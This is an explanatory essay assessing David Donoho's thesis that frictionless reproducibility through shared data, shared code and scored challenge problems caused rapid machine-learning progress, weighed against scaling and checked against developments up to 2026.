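# Donoho's frictionless reproducibility thesis: an explanation of rapid progress in machine learning

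## The article and the three research practices it credits

Frictionless reproducibility is the condition in which anyone can immediately rerun and modify a published computation because the data, the code and a scored task are openly available. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2024) argues that this condition explains why machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, moved so fast in the decade before 2023. In those years computers became much better at recognizing images, handling language, playing games and predicting the shapes of proteins. Donoho attributes this progress to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that ran on other people's machines, and competing for scores on the same public tasks.

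Donoho's background is in mathematics. MacTutor's *David Donoho Awards* lists the 2018 Gauss Prize among his honors, and the International Mathematical Union's *Gauss Prize Citation* singles out his work on signal processing. That work includes compressed sensing, a way to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the classical limit requires, which has shortened MRI scans. Donoho admits that he at first found it hard to accept that a whole research community could do largely without theorems. He calls that community's work empirical machine learning, meaning research that judges methods by their measured performance on shared tasks.

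Donoho wrote the article in response to public alarm about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year, the signatories of an open letter asked for a pause in AI research, a US Senate committee heard testimony from OpenAI and IBM, and the European Commission declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Donoho thought people had correctly noticed a sudden acceleration in progress but attributed it to the wrong cause.

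The article began as a contribution to a session on the next fifty years of data science at the 2023 Joint Statistical Meetings in Toronto. Donoho posted the preprint in October 2023. The journal version appeared in *Harvard Data Science Review*, issue 6.1, Winter 2024, though library catalogs date it April 1, 2024. The journal published sixteen discussions of it, which Gelman (2024) lists in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Donoho replied in July with his *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* (2024).

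### Two rival explanations

Donoho was arguing against the idea that an AI singularity is near, meaning a point at which AI improves so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. John von Neumann applied the word to the history of technology, taking it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function's behavior breaks down. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plotted the time between notable events in history and saw the gaps shrinking toward zero. Donoho keeps the idea of an interval falling to zero but applies it to the human effort of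 reproducing a computation, hence his term "reproducibility singularity" and the article's title.

Donoho also argued against scaling as the explanation for rapid progress in machine learning. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for it in a 2019 blog post, "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had kept building their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. General methods that could use more computation then overtook those programs, because computation kept getting cheaper. On this account, machine learning sped up mainly because computers and datasets grew. Donoho calls reliance on this method "brutal scaling" and thinks it will soon cost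 too much to continue.

### Data, code and a scored task

Data sharing, in Donoho's sense, means recording a phenomenon in digital form and making the resulting dataset available to anyone. Code sharing means releasing enough for another researcher to rerun the whole computation and get the published number. A challenge problem is a research task with a shared public dataset, a fixed numerical score, competing entrants and a public leaderboard. The dataset and scoring rule together make a benchmark, which people can use in private and which becomes a challenge problem once they compete on it publicly.

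Donoho insists that all of this be available immediately, to programs as well as people, without anyone's permission. If getting a dataset means writing to its owner, signing an agreement and waiting three weeks, the few people who already planned to work on the problem will wait, but the many with only half an idea will not bother. Code available only on request deters people in the same way, and those who receive it may doubt that it is the version used for the paper. A committee that scores entries once a year gives each entrant one round of feedback a year, while automatic scoring can give several a day.

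Donoho saw the effect of ease of use firsthand in biology, with Seurat, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells. Within a few meetings, a collaborator went from wondering whether to trust the new tool to telling him that nobody would take results seriously without it. Donoho studied some of the competing packages and concluded that Seurat spread because it was the easiest to pick up and made attractive plots, almost regardless of its technical ideas. This is his own recollection, and it also complicates his argument, since a tool that spreads for those reasons need not be the best one.

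To show that a field needs all three practices, he removes them one at a time.

| What researchers have | What they lack | What is blocked | Donoho's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A challenge problem | No defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a challenge problem | Shared code | Nobody can build on others' code | The Netflix Prize, biometric contests run by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
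| Code and a challenge problem | Shared data | No common test | Clinical research on patients |

Without a challenge problem, a researcher might explore a dataset, report the findings and post the scripts. Others can check the work, but they don't know what would count as an improvement. A challenge problem scores each contribution with a single number that others can reproduce and then try to beat. In Donoho's view, this is why researchers care about reproducing each other's work.

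The Netflix Prize, which paid out $1 million in 2009 for better predictions of customers' film choices, had the data and the score, but entrants did not widely share their code, even after the contest. The leaderboard in such a contest shows entrants who is ahead, but not necessarily how they got there. Donoho, a statistician, also worries that when the top entries are close, a set of random adjustments can win by luck, and outsiders who cannot inspect the method have trouble telling luck from a good idea.

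Shared data is hardest to get in medicine. Patient records are private, and often only a few credentialed researchers see them, under nondisclosure agreements. Their papers may still describe the task, the algorithm and the result. But if one hospital reports 85 percent accuracy on its own patients and another reports 88 percent on its own, the difference may come from the patients rather than the algorithms. Donoho thinks this arrangement is by far the rarest of the three, though clinical medicine as a whole produces about a million papers a year.

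Donoho infers all of this from what researchers can and can't do in each situation. He does not measure how fast the fields in the table moved.

### One turn of the leaderboard

In a hypothetical challenge problem, programs must identify the disease on a photographed leaf. The organizers have published 50,000 labeled photographs for training and kept back another 10,000 whose labels only the scoring program can read. The leading entry labels 91.0 percent of the hidden photographs correctly, and a link to its code appears beside the score.

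A doctoral student in another country follows the link. The download includes the complete software setup, so the program runs on the first try. She trains the model and submits it unaltered, and the scoring program returns 91.0. She has now confirmed the result and has a working copy of the best known method.

Next she looks at the mistakes the leader's model makes on training photographs she has set aside, and many of them involve leaves in shade. She adds a step that evens out the lighting before a photograph reaches the model. Then she varies two settings that the leader had left alone. The model makes fewer mistakes, so she submits the new version. It scores 91.6, which puts her in first place, and she posts her code. That evening the former leader downloads it, keeps the lighting step, drops one of her settings and adds an idea from a third team.

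None of this required deep insight. Donoho says that many papers in empirical machine learning report either an extra processing step around an existing program or a better choice of its settings. These small gains compound, however. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), Donoho reports the linguist Mark Liberman's finding that error rates on such tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. For example, if the floor is still far off, an error rate of 20 percent that falls by a tenth of its value each year will be below 10 percent after seven years.

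Donoho calls a community that works this way a frictionless research exchange. Its members constantly take, modify and return one another's data, code and results. He compares it with a financial exchange, except that the trading produces critical review instead of prices. For example, the student's rival reviewed her lighting step by keeping it, without any committee. The exchange also depends on people having the habit, because one researcher can post everything and still prompt no further work if no one else cares about the score.

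Computational scientists used to work to a weaker standard that Donoho calls in-principle reproducibility, and many still do. They share some of the data and code and describe the rest in the paper, so that a determined reader can eventually rebuild roughly the same result. Any undocumented step or choice made by hand may end the attempt. The student with the leaves might have spent three months this way without learning whether the fault was hers or the authors'. Donoho recalls that skepticism was nearly universal as a result, with experienced researchers doubting other groups' results and preferring their own.

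Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, is closer but still falls short, because one program is only one piece of a published experiment. The experiment depends on particular versions of many programs, their settings, the data and the order of the steps. Virtualization and containers made it practical to share the rest. These tools package an entire computing environment so that it runs the same way on another machine, and they matured long after the open-source movement began.

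### Where the practices came from

The campaign for code that others can rerun owes a great deal to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who made images of the earth's interior from seismic data. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described publications on CD-ROM in which a reader could press a button in a figure's caption to recompute the figure from its data and programs. Their test was to delete every figure marked reproducible, give the command to rebuild them, and see whether they came back, which they wrote that a clerk could do. By their count, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations in their group's latest report were reproducible.

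Donoho was an early advocate of reproducible research. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) presented a free library of more than 700 files for work with wavelets, a mathematical tool for analyzing signals. The library included the scripts behind the figures in their group's articles. To explain why it was needed, they told a story, a composite of two real incidents, in which an author can no longer say which settings produced a picture in his published paper, and has left the description vague for that reason. They summarized Claerbout's view in a slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete software and the instructions that generated the figures. In 2008, *15 Years of Reproducible Research in Computational Harmonic Analysis*, by Donoho, Maleki and colleagues,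 described fifteen years of working this way.

Challenge problems have a different origin, and Donoho's account of it follows Liberman's. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that the field was prone to "glamor and deceit" because its researchers admired theories of language that did not translate anything well. His verdict nearly ended the work in the United States for decades. It revived when researchers answered his criticism by measuring their results. A team at IBM obtained Canadian government documents in both English and French and began to make definite progress. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted scored competitions for machine translation, and NIST, the US standards institute, prepared the hidden test data and refereed. Competitions in speaker identification, fingerprint recognition and information retrieval followed.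 Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on data they cannot see.

Donoho first made this argument to statisticians at Princeton in 2015, in the talk that became *50 Years of Data Science*. There he called the common task framework, combined with a culture that prizes prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The framework did not include shared code, although he noted that it made the competitions easier to join. By 2023 he considered shared code indispensable. This change makes one of his examples awkward, because in the earlier paper he counts fingerprint recognition among DARPA's successes, while in the later one he cites DARPA's biometric contests as an example of what goes wrong when competitors don't share their code.

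## Do the three practices explain the speed-up?

Donoho's causal argument has four steps. He does not number them, but they are easier to test separately.

### 1. Fields with all three practices progress fastest

Donoho says the difference between fields with all three practices and other fields is "night and day". His main example is empirical machine learning, which has adopted the practices most fully. He also notes that by September 2023 Google Scholar's ten most cited publications included three conferences in machine learning and computer vision, alongside *Nature* and *Science*, and that none of the three was on the list ten years earlier. But citations measure attention, and a field with many researchers who cite each other can move up that list without solving its problems any faster.

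Another of Donoho's examples fits the argument less well. In January 2020 virologists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online, and within days researchers around the world were analyzing it and designing vaccines. Donoho credits shared data and code for this speed, but there was no leaderboard, so only two of the three practices were present.

Comparing fields is difficult because their problems differ. A program that labels photographs is much easier to score and cheaper to test again than a cancer drug. Researchers who work on easily scored problems would probably set up leaderboards early, but would probably also progress quickly without them. Tracking whether a field sped up after it adopted the practices would give better evidence.

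Donoho took part in one such attempt, the NUScon contest, which Adam Schuyler helped organize. Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy to work out the structure of molecules, and they can save a lot of time by recording only some of the measurements and reconstructing the rest. Entrants competed to improve the reconstruction methods, building theirs on a shared computing platform that ran and scored them almost automatically on synthetic data. Donoho reports that the contest brought more chemists to the technique and to the platform. He does not say how much the reconstructions improved, or whether they improved faster than before.

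He also describes a contest that Stephen Ruberg and colleagues ran on finding subgroups of patients in clinical trials, which drew more than 100 competitors. It too used synthetic data, which suggests a way around the privacy rules that keep real patient records out of public contests.

Cognitive science is further from adopting Donoho's practices. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends them to the field and cites a large check of published work, which found that 38 percent of the code was unusable and only 31 percent of the workflows could be reproduced. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* applies his idea to brain research. These papers are evidence that other scientists find the practices attractive, but neither shows an effect on the rate of progress, because neither compares that rate before and after the practices were adopted.

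A reader commenting on *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* doubts that the practices will spread as easily as Donoho expects, because companies often gain more by keeping code secret than by sharing it, and the law protects medical and educational records. The reader had entered contests on Kaggle, a commercial platform, where the organizers had renamed the variables "Var1" to "Var400" to protect their data. Entrants could compete for a score, but they couldn't tell what the variables measured. By this reader's account, Donoho's rejoinder emphasizes the social side of data science and acknowledges the obstacles, but still treats open practices as bound to prevail.

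It is also unclear how fully machine learning met the condition. The current boom in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dates from a contest result in 2012. *OpenML* (2014), which presents a platform for sharing experiments, reports that most work in the field was still published only as papers, with the results summarized as tables and outlines of programs. Studies regularly contradicted each other because they used different datasets.

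*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) describes an attempt to rerun 18 neural-network methods for recommending products. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques often beat six of those. By then people were sharing the core of their programs more often, but many left out the code that prepared the data, tuned the settings and ran the competing methods, which outsiders need to check whether the new method performed better.

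The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, says that colleagues in computer science complain of the same problem at their top conferences. He blames incentives. A professor may supervise many students, each of whom needs several conference papers a year, and each paper has to announce a breakthrough. No lab makes that many breakthroughs, so people tune a method to the problem at hand and leave out the details. *Reproducibility* (2025) still describes AI research's reproducibility protocols as weak.

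Donoho allows for some of this by calling the decade's reproducibility only nearly frictionless, and Gelman agrees that every reduction in friction helps. Machine learning researchers probably did share more than most scientists, so this step is plausible as a matter of degree. But if they still shared patchily in 2014 and 2019, sharing can't easily explain a jump in 2012.

### 2. The practices cause the speed by tightening the loop of trial and improvement

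Donoho argues that progress would have been much slower without sharing, because fewer people could have made meaningful contributions and researchers' doubts about each other's results would have reduced their enthusiasm. Leaderboards also motivate people. Liberman noticed that entrants in even the earliest contests became absorbed in adjusting a model, submitting it and trying again.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with Donoho that these practices drove machine learning and has tried to explain why. He compares competition on a leaderboard to distributed optimization, in which many computers search for the lowest value of the same function and exchange what they find. The function is the error rate on the benchmark, and each research group is one of the computers. Shared code lets every group start from the best point anyone has reached. Recht thinks exactly why this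 works so well is still an open question, and he wishes more people would study it.

The analogy also suggests that scoring thousands of entries on the same test could favor methods that suit that test's photographs but do no better on others, which statisticians call overfitting. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raised this worry in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms; division of labor*, a 2023 post on Gelman's blog. She agreed that frictionless reproducibility had been a critical driver of success, but found it hard to tell how much of that success was overfitting to the standard benchmarks. She had seen a graph in which the best models' guaranteed resistance to deliberately altered inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years.

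Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this worry directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and by 3 to 15 percent on the smaller CIFAR-10. But improvements on the old tests went with larger improvements on the new ones. The team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that years of reusing the old tests had not caused the drop.

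In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who has written a machine learning textbook with Recht, concludes that in general model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but scores don't. A researcher deciding whose code to copy needs only the rankings. To test whether rankings carry over, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

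Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and reused it for years, and the rankings still held up. This is good evidence that the loop was picking out real improvements, though it doesn't show how much faster they came.

Hardt thinks language models have put this reliability at risk. They train on text from across the internet, so nobody knows how much of a model's training data resembles the test, and a worse model may score higher because it trained on more of that material. Evaluators can correct for this by training every model on the same test-like material before testing it. Evaluators also now combine scores on many tasks into one ranking. The tasks act like voters in an election, and adding a weak model can change the order of the models at the top.

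The hardest problem arises when a model becomes better than the people grading it. Evaluators can have other models do the grading, but models favor their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias, but when the model being tested is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

Recht's *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) describes a related change in how companies present their models. Recht recalls that OpenAI backed its claims for GPT-2 with fairly standard benchmarks, but announced GPT-4 in what he calls a press release formatted like a paper, which boasted of the model's answers on standardized exams. He expects customers' spending, not leaderboards, to decide which systems are good. So the evidence for the mechanism Donoho proposes is strongest for the image recognition of the 2010s and weaker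 for the chatbots that prompted Donoho's article.

The loop also needs a scored task. Seurat, a gene-analysis package that won biologists over by being easy to use, came with shared data and code but no such task. A data scientist from industry picked up the example in a comment on Gelman's blog post, writing that the tools in daily use had plenty of "frictionless" and almost no "reproducibility". One example was Prophet, which the commenter said is the most popular forecasting package but does terribly in accuracy comparisons.

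Donoho replied that he loved the comment and that they agreed. He wrote that reproducibility brings steady improvement only where there is a defined task with a score. That is consistent with his article, but it means Seurat can't count as evidence for the argument, because the package shows how fast a tool can spread, not whether a field is improving.

Convenience can also affect which methods researchers try, even when they have a score to compare them by. Donoho himself suspects that researchers neglect prediction methods based on decision trees, which often work well on tabular data, because the shared code for deep learning is more polished. If few people enter tree-based methods in contests, nobody learns how they compare with deep learning.

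Gelman objects more broadly that openness doesn't guarantee quality, since honest researchers who share everything can still do bad science. Rerunning a program reproduces any mistakes in it, and Farris (2022) argues that conferences should focus on whether an independent team can reach the same findings rather than on whether authors attach their code.

In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer, Donoho and others urged machine learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, because peer review lets flawed papers through. The proposal is slightly at odds with Donoho's earlier claim that a frictionless research exchange produces critical review by itself.

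Gelman also objects to a passage in which Donoho endorses the view that only projects with all three practices are "truly empirical science". Since the practices are recent, this would disqualify almost all earlier science, and Gelman finds it hard to believe that Donoho means it. He is right about the passage, but the claim that the practices caused the speed-up doesn't depend on it, because sharing could speed up research that was already empirical.

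### 3. Benchmark competition produced similar gains before deep learning

If the practices drive progress, they should have worked with older methods too, and Donoho says they did. He points to several decades of contests in recognizing faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text, in which programs went from poor performance to human level using various techniques that predate deep learning. When a commenter on Gelman's blog said the real drivers were computing power, larger datasets and the nature of the problems, Donoho answered that challenges had produced progress "again and again across decades" without brutal scaling.

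This history suggests that scored competition helps. It is weaker evidence for the three practices together, because some of those contests ran without shared code. Computers also became much faster over those decades, so even contestants who weren't trying to win by scale had more computing power each year. And Donoho gives no rates of improvement for the older contests, so a reader can't judge whether the gains were similar.

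Protein structure prediction is the hardest case for Donoho's thesis. In CASP, a contest usually held every two years since 1994, researchers predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Donoho says that CASP followed all three practices "rigorously" and gradually improved the field's predictions.

Until 2016, the contest's best entries typically scored about 40 or less out of 100 on the hardest proteins. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered in 2018 and reached nearly 60 with AlphaFold. In 2020, its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all proteins.

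A critic of Donoho could argue that more than twenty years of open competition brought slow progress, and that the jump came when a rich company arrived with new methods. Donoho himself attributes the win to DeepMind having "deployed overwhelming computational resources", the explanation he rejects for machine learning as a whole.

There is also evidence for Donoho's view. The contest had defined the problem and provided trusted judging, and DeepMind trained its system on protein structures that biologists had been depositing in a public archive for decades. Donoho adds that the new ideas came from machine learning, where the practices were strongest, and that protein researchers had come to share more data and code over time, so the early contests were less frictionless than the later ones. Recht observes that people declared protein folding solved because AlphaFold did so well in a competition,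 and the work later won a Nobel Prize.

All of this fits a weaker thesis than Donoho's. Open data and a public contest made the breakthrough possible and let everyone recognize it, but they don't seem to have determined how quickly it came.

### 4. Deep learning and transformers were replaceable

Donoho concludes that the particular methods mattered less than people think. He maintains that other methods could have produced many striking improvements even if deep learning had not taken off in 2012 and researchers had not adopted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. "The script would be the same", he says, with different stars in the leading roles. He can praise a performance by Glenn Close without believing that Meryl Streep would have been worse in the part. *Data Science* (2025) fairly calls this a "counterfactual conjecture".

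AlexNet, a deep network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, it mislabeled 16.4 percent of the images, far fewer than any other entry. Companies then hired thousands of people and spent billions of dollars on the winning approach. Donoho thinks that if another approach had won, companies would have invested in that instead, and it would have improved for a decade. Recht partly agrees, since he thinks people now use neural networks rather than some other method because of the ImageNet contest.

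Donoho cites a 2020 paper by John Zarka, Louis Thiry and colleagues as proof that an alternative existed. Their system first passes each image through a fixed transform built from wavelets, which needs no training. It then learns a single dictionary of patterns and a classifier that uses them. The system labeled the 2012 ImageNet data more accurately than AlexNet had, and Donoho considers it easier to explain and much less demanding to compute.

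The example is weaker than he makes it sound. The system arrived eight years after AlexNet, when the field had already learned a great deal from AlexNet's successors. It is also a deep network (the paper is titled "Deep network classification by scattering and homotopy dictionary learning"), so it shows only that one kind of deep network could have replaced another. And matching AlexNet doesn't show that this alternative could have kept improving for as long as the leading networks, which were far ahead of AlexNet by 2020.

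The contest's earlier record is too short to show what would have happened otherwise. AI Impacts notes that the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet entered.

Donoho names no substitute for the transformer. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time, and Hardt says it took over quickly because it was much easier to scale up. If few other designs are as easy to scale up, finding another might have taken many years, however openly researchers shared their code.

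Donoho also writes that other methods would have improved similarly if civilization had invested equivalent resources in them. This condition weakens his whole argument, because the investment may be what mattered. He roughly estimates that the world's computing budget grew about 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began, and that new hardware and better ways of organizing computation added another factor of 1,000. Machine learning gained much more computing power, money and talent in the same decade in which its researchers learned to share, and Donoho cites no study that separates the effects of those resources from the effects of sharing.

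The effects of the practices and the funding may be hard to separate. Shared code let the thousands of new recruits learn the methods quickly, and funding paid for the machines to run it on, so the code and the funding probably made each other more useful. To find out how much the practices contributed, someone would have to compare groups that had similar budgets and problems but differed in whether they shared their code.

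## Scale and secrecy as rival explanations

Funding and sharing grew together in the decade Donoho describes, but after 2023 the leading AI companies spent far more on computing while keeping more of their research private. Donoho had made forecasts about both scale and closed laboratories, so the years since 2023 are a partial check on his thesis.

### Donoho's case against scaling

Donoho looked at plots of performance against dataset and model size. He concluded that performance improves either logarithmically or as a power law with an exponent close to zero, which he called "behavior as bad as I've ever seen documented in empirical scientific work".

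Under such a power law for computing power, error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computing power and a is a fixed positive number. If a = 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Halving the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

Donoho thought society would refuse to pay for further scaling. Data centers already used a noticeable share of the world's energy, and aging populations would want to spend their savings on medicine and nursing. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and he saw no concrete path to another leap. He considered the earlier scaling a speculative bet that had succeeded "by amazing luck".

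Donoho also disputes Sutton's history, in which general methods win because computing keeps getting cheaper. His main counterexample is the fast Fourier transform, a 1960s shortcut for breaking a signal into its frequencies. For n numbers, it needs roughly n log n steps instead of the direct method's n², or about 20 million instead of a trillion when n is a million. He argues that ideas like this made smartphones and global communications possible, which gave people a reason to keep buying faster chips.

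One objection to the power-law argument is that small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 200-step task about 13 percent of the time. In the example above, a thousandfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 29 percent, which raises the completion rate to about 24 percent. A customer might pay a lot for a program that succeeds nearly twice as often, even though the error curve looks almost flat.

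Language models can also improve without moving along that curve. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't reflect this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Improvement of this kind counts against Donoho's view that progress would become unaffordable, but it fits his view that new methods matter.

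He made three forecasts that people can now check, at least in part:

- **Scale.** In the decade after 2023, brute force was unlikely to pay off as it had before, because training costs couldn't grow by another factor of 100 or 1,000. He also expected belief in scaling to fade, but gave no date.
- **Closed laboratories.** The advantage that scale gave the big companies was "likely temporary", because researchers working in the open were closing the gap.
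- **Diffusion.** Someone would soon surpass any one laboratory's achievement, and it would spread everywhere. Donoho quoted a leaked memo in which a Google employee wrote "we have no moat", meaning that nothing protected the company's lead.

### Spending and methods since 2023

Companies have been much more willing to pay than Donoho expected. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a ninetyfold increase in the annual rate. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

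These figures don't refute his forecast, because they cover all of a company's computing and his forecast was about the cost of training. Anthropic was also small in 2023. Individual training runs have grown less than many people assumed. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still have used more.

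Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers measure part of this progress as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power better methods need to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

That changes Donoho's arithmetic, because error is now proportional to (E × C)^(−a), where E is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling efficiency therefore reduces error as much as doubling computing power. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computing power in about two and a half years. The millionfold increase that halves the error in the earlier example takes just under eight years, if the rate lasts that long.

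Donoho partly anticipated this. He complained that machine learning gave researchers little credit for matching a result at much lower cost, and asked whether the field was overlooking "tremendous efficiencies lying in plain sight". It probably was, and companies that spend billions on computing have had a strong reason to look for them.

OpenAI's data suggest that methods may have improved even faster in 2026. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed these losses for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested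 a slowdown.

But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that scale could explain much of the change. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it benefited from two years of ordinary research and a delayed increase in computing power at the same time. According to a METR note summarized by the Swedish technology site Techkoll (2026), broader capability indices also show no matching jump. The loss data therefore support Donoho less clearly than Kaplan's figures do.

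Ideas are also difficult to separate from scale, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to L^0.55 × R^0.45, where L is research labor and R is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, a laboratory with the same researchers and ten times the computing power for experiments would progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that a company can use more computing power to develop better methods as well as to train bigger models.

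Donoho was right, then, that ideas would matter a great deal after 2023. But the gains Kaplan describes were made inside a closed company, so they are not evidence that openness speeds progress. In the years before 2023, the period Donoho was trying to explain, growth in computing power seems to have improved language models even more than better methods did.

### How quickly others catch up

The best test of Donoho's forecast about diffusion is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public.

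Open-weight models were far behind proprietary ones when Donoho wrote. SemiAnalysis, the outlet that published the "no moat" memo, compared models on a composite of four benchmarks. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open-weight model that scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay in days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public.

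| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind the frontier. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model launched in October, before its weights were public, only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked above it on another widely used index.

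Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test data are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. This is likely in part because developers can prepare their models for public tests, which would make open-weight models look closer than they are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

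Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so Donoho's forecast that advances would spread quickly has held up well. His forecast about closed laboratories has done worse. They still had the best models three years later, and Raschka's figures show no steady decline in the delay. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. If a company always stays three months ahead, its lead isn't temporary for its customers.

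Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* identifies coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, as the first clear technical area that closed laboratories can dominate. These laboratories may be able to train the agents directly on feedback from users. Competitors can't download that feedback, so the laboratories' advantage would come from unshared data, the same obstacle Donoho describes in medicine.

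Downloadable weights don't meet Donoho's standard either. Someone who has the weights can run a model and adapt it, but can't repeat the training or find out which part of it produced an improvement. If the leader in the leaf contest had shared only the finished program, without the code that trained it, the student could have submitted it and scored 91.0, but she couldn't have changed one step and trained the model again. Scale also adds friction, because few people could afford to repeat a large training run even if a company released everything.

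### The retreat from sharing

Academic researchers have also begun to share less. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) studied the papers accepted at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code had risen for several years but fell markedly at all five conferences in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023. The share releasing trained weights also fell, though less sharply. A shift in topics doesn't obviously explain these declines, because topics that call for experiments were becoming more common.

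The team also found that papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. This fits Donoho's claim that shared code helps ideas spread, though better papers may simply be more likely to come with code. Among the repositories that other projects acknowledged using, the top 20 percent received 81.5 percent of the acknowledgments. Much recent progress appears to build on a few large models whose developers released the weights but not always the training code or data.

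The field also lost its main public record of leaderboards. Papers with Code, launched in 2018, linked papers to code and collected benchmark results. It joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise that it would stay neutral, open and free. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the site disappeared in mid-2025 and that some of its historical results and links to independent code are not fully recoverable. Hugging Face said it would continue the work, but it accepts results only for models publicly available on its own platform.

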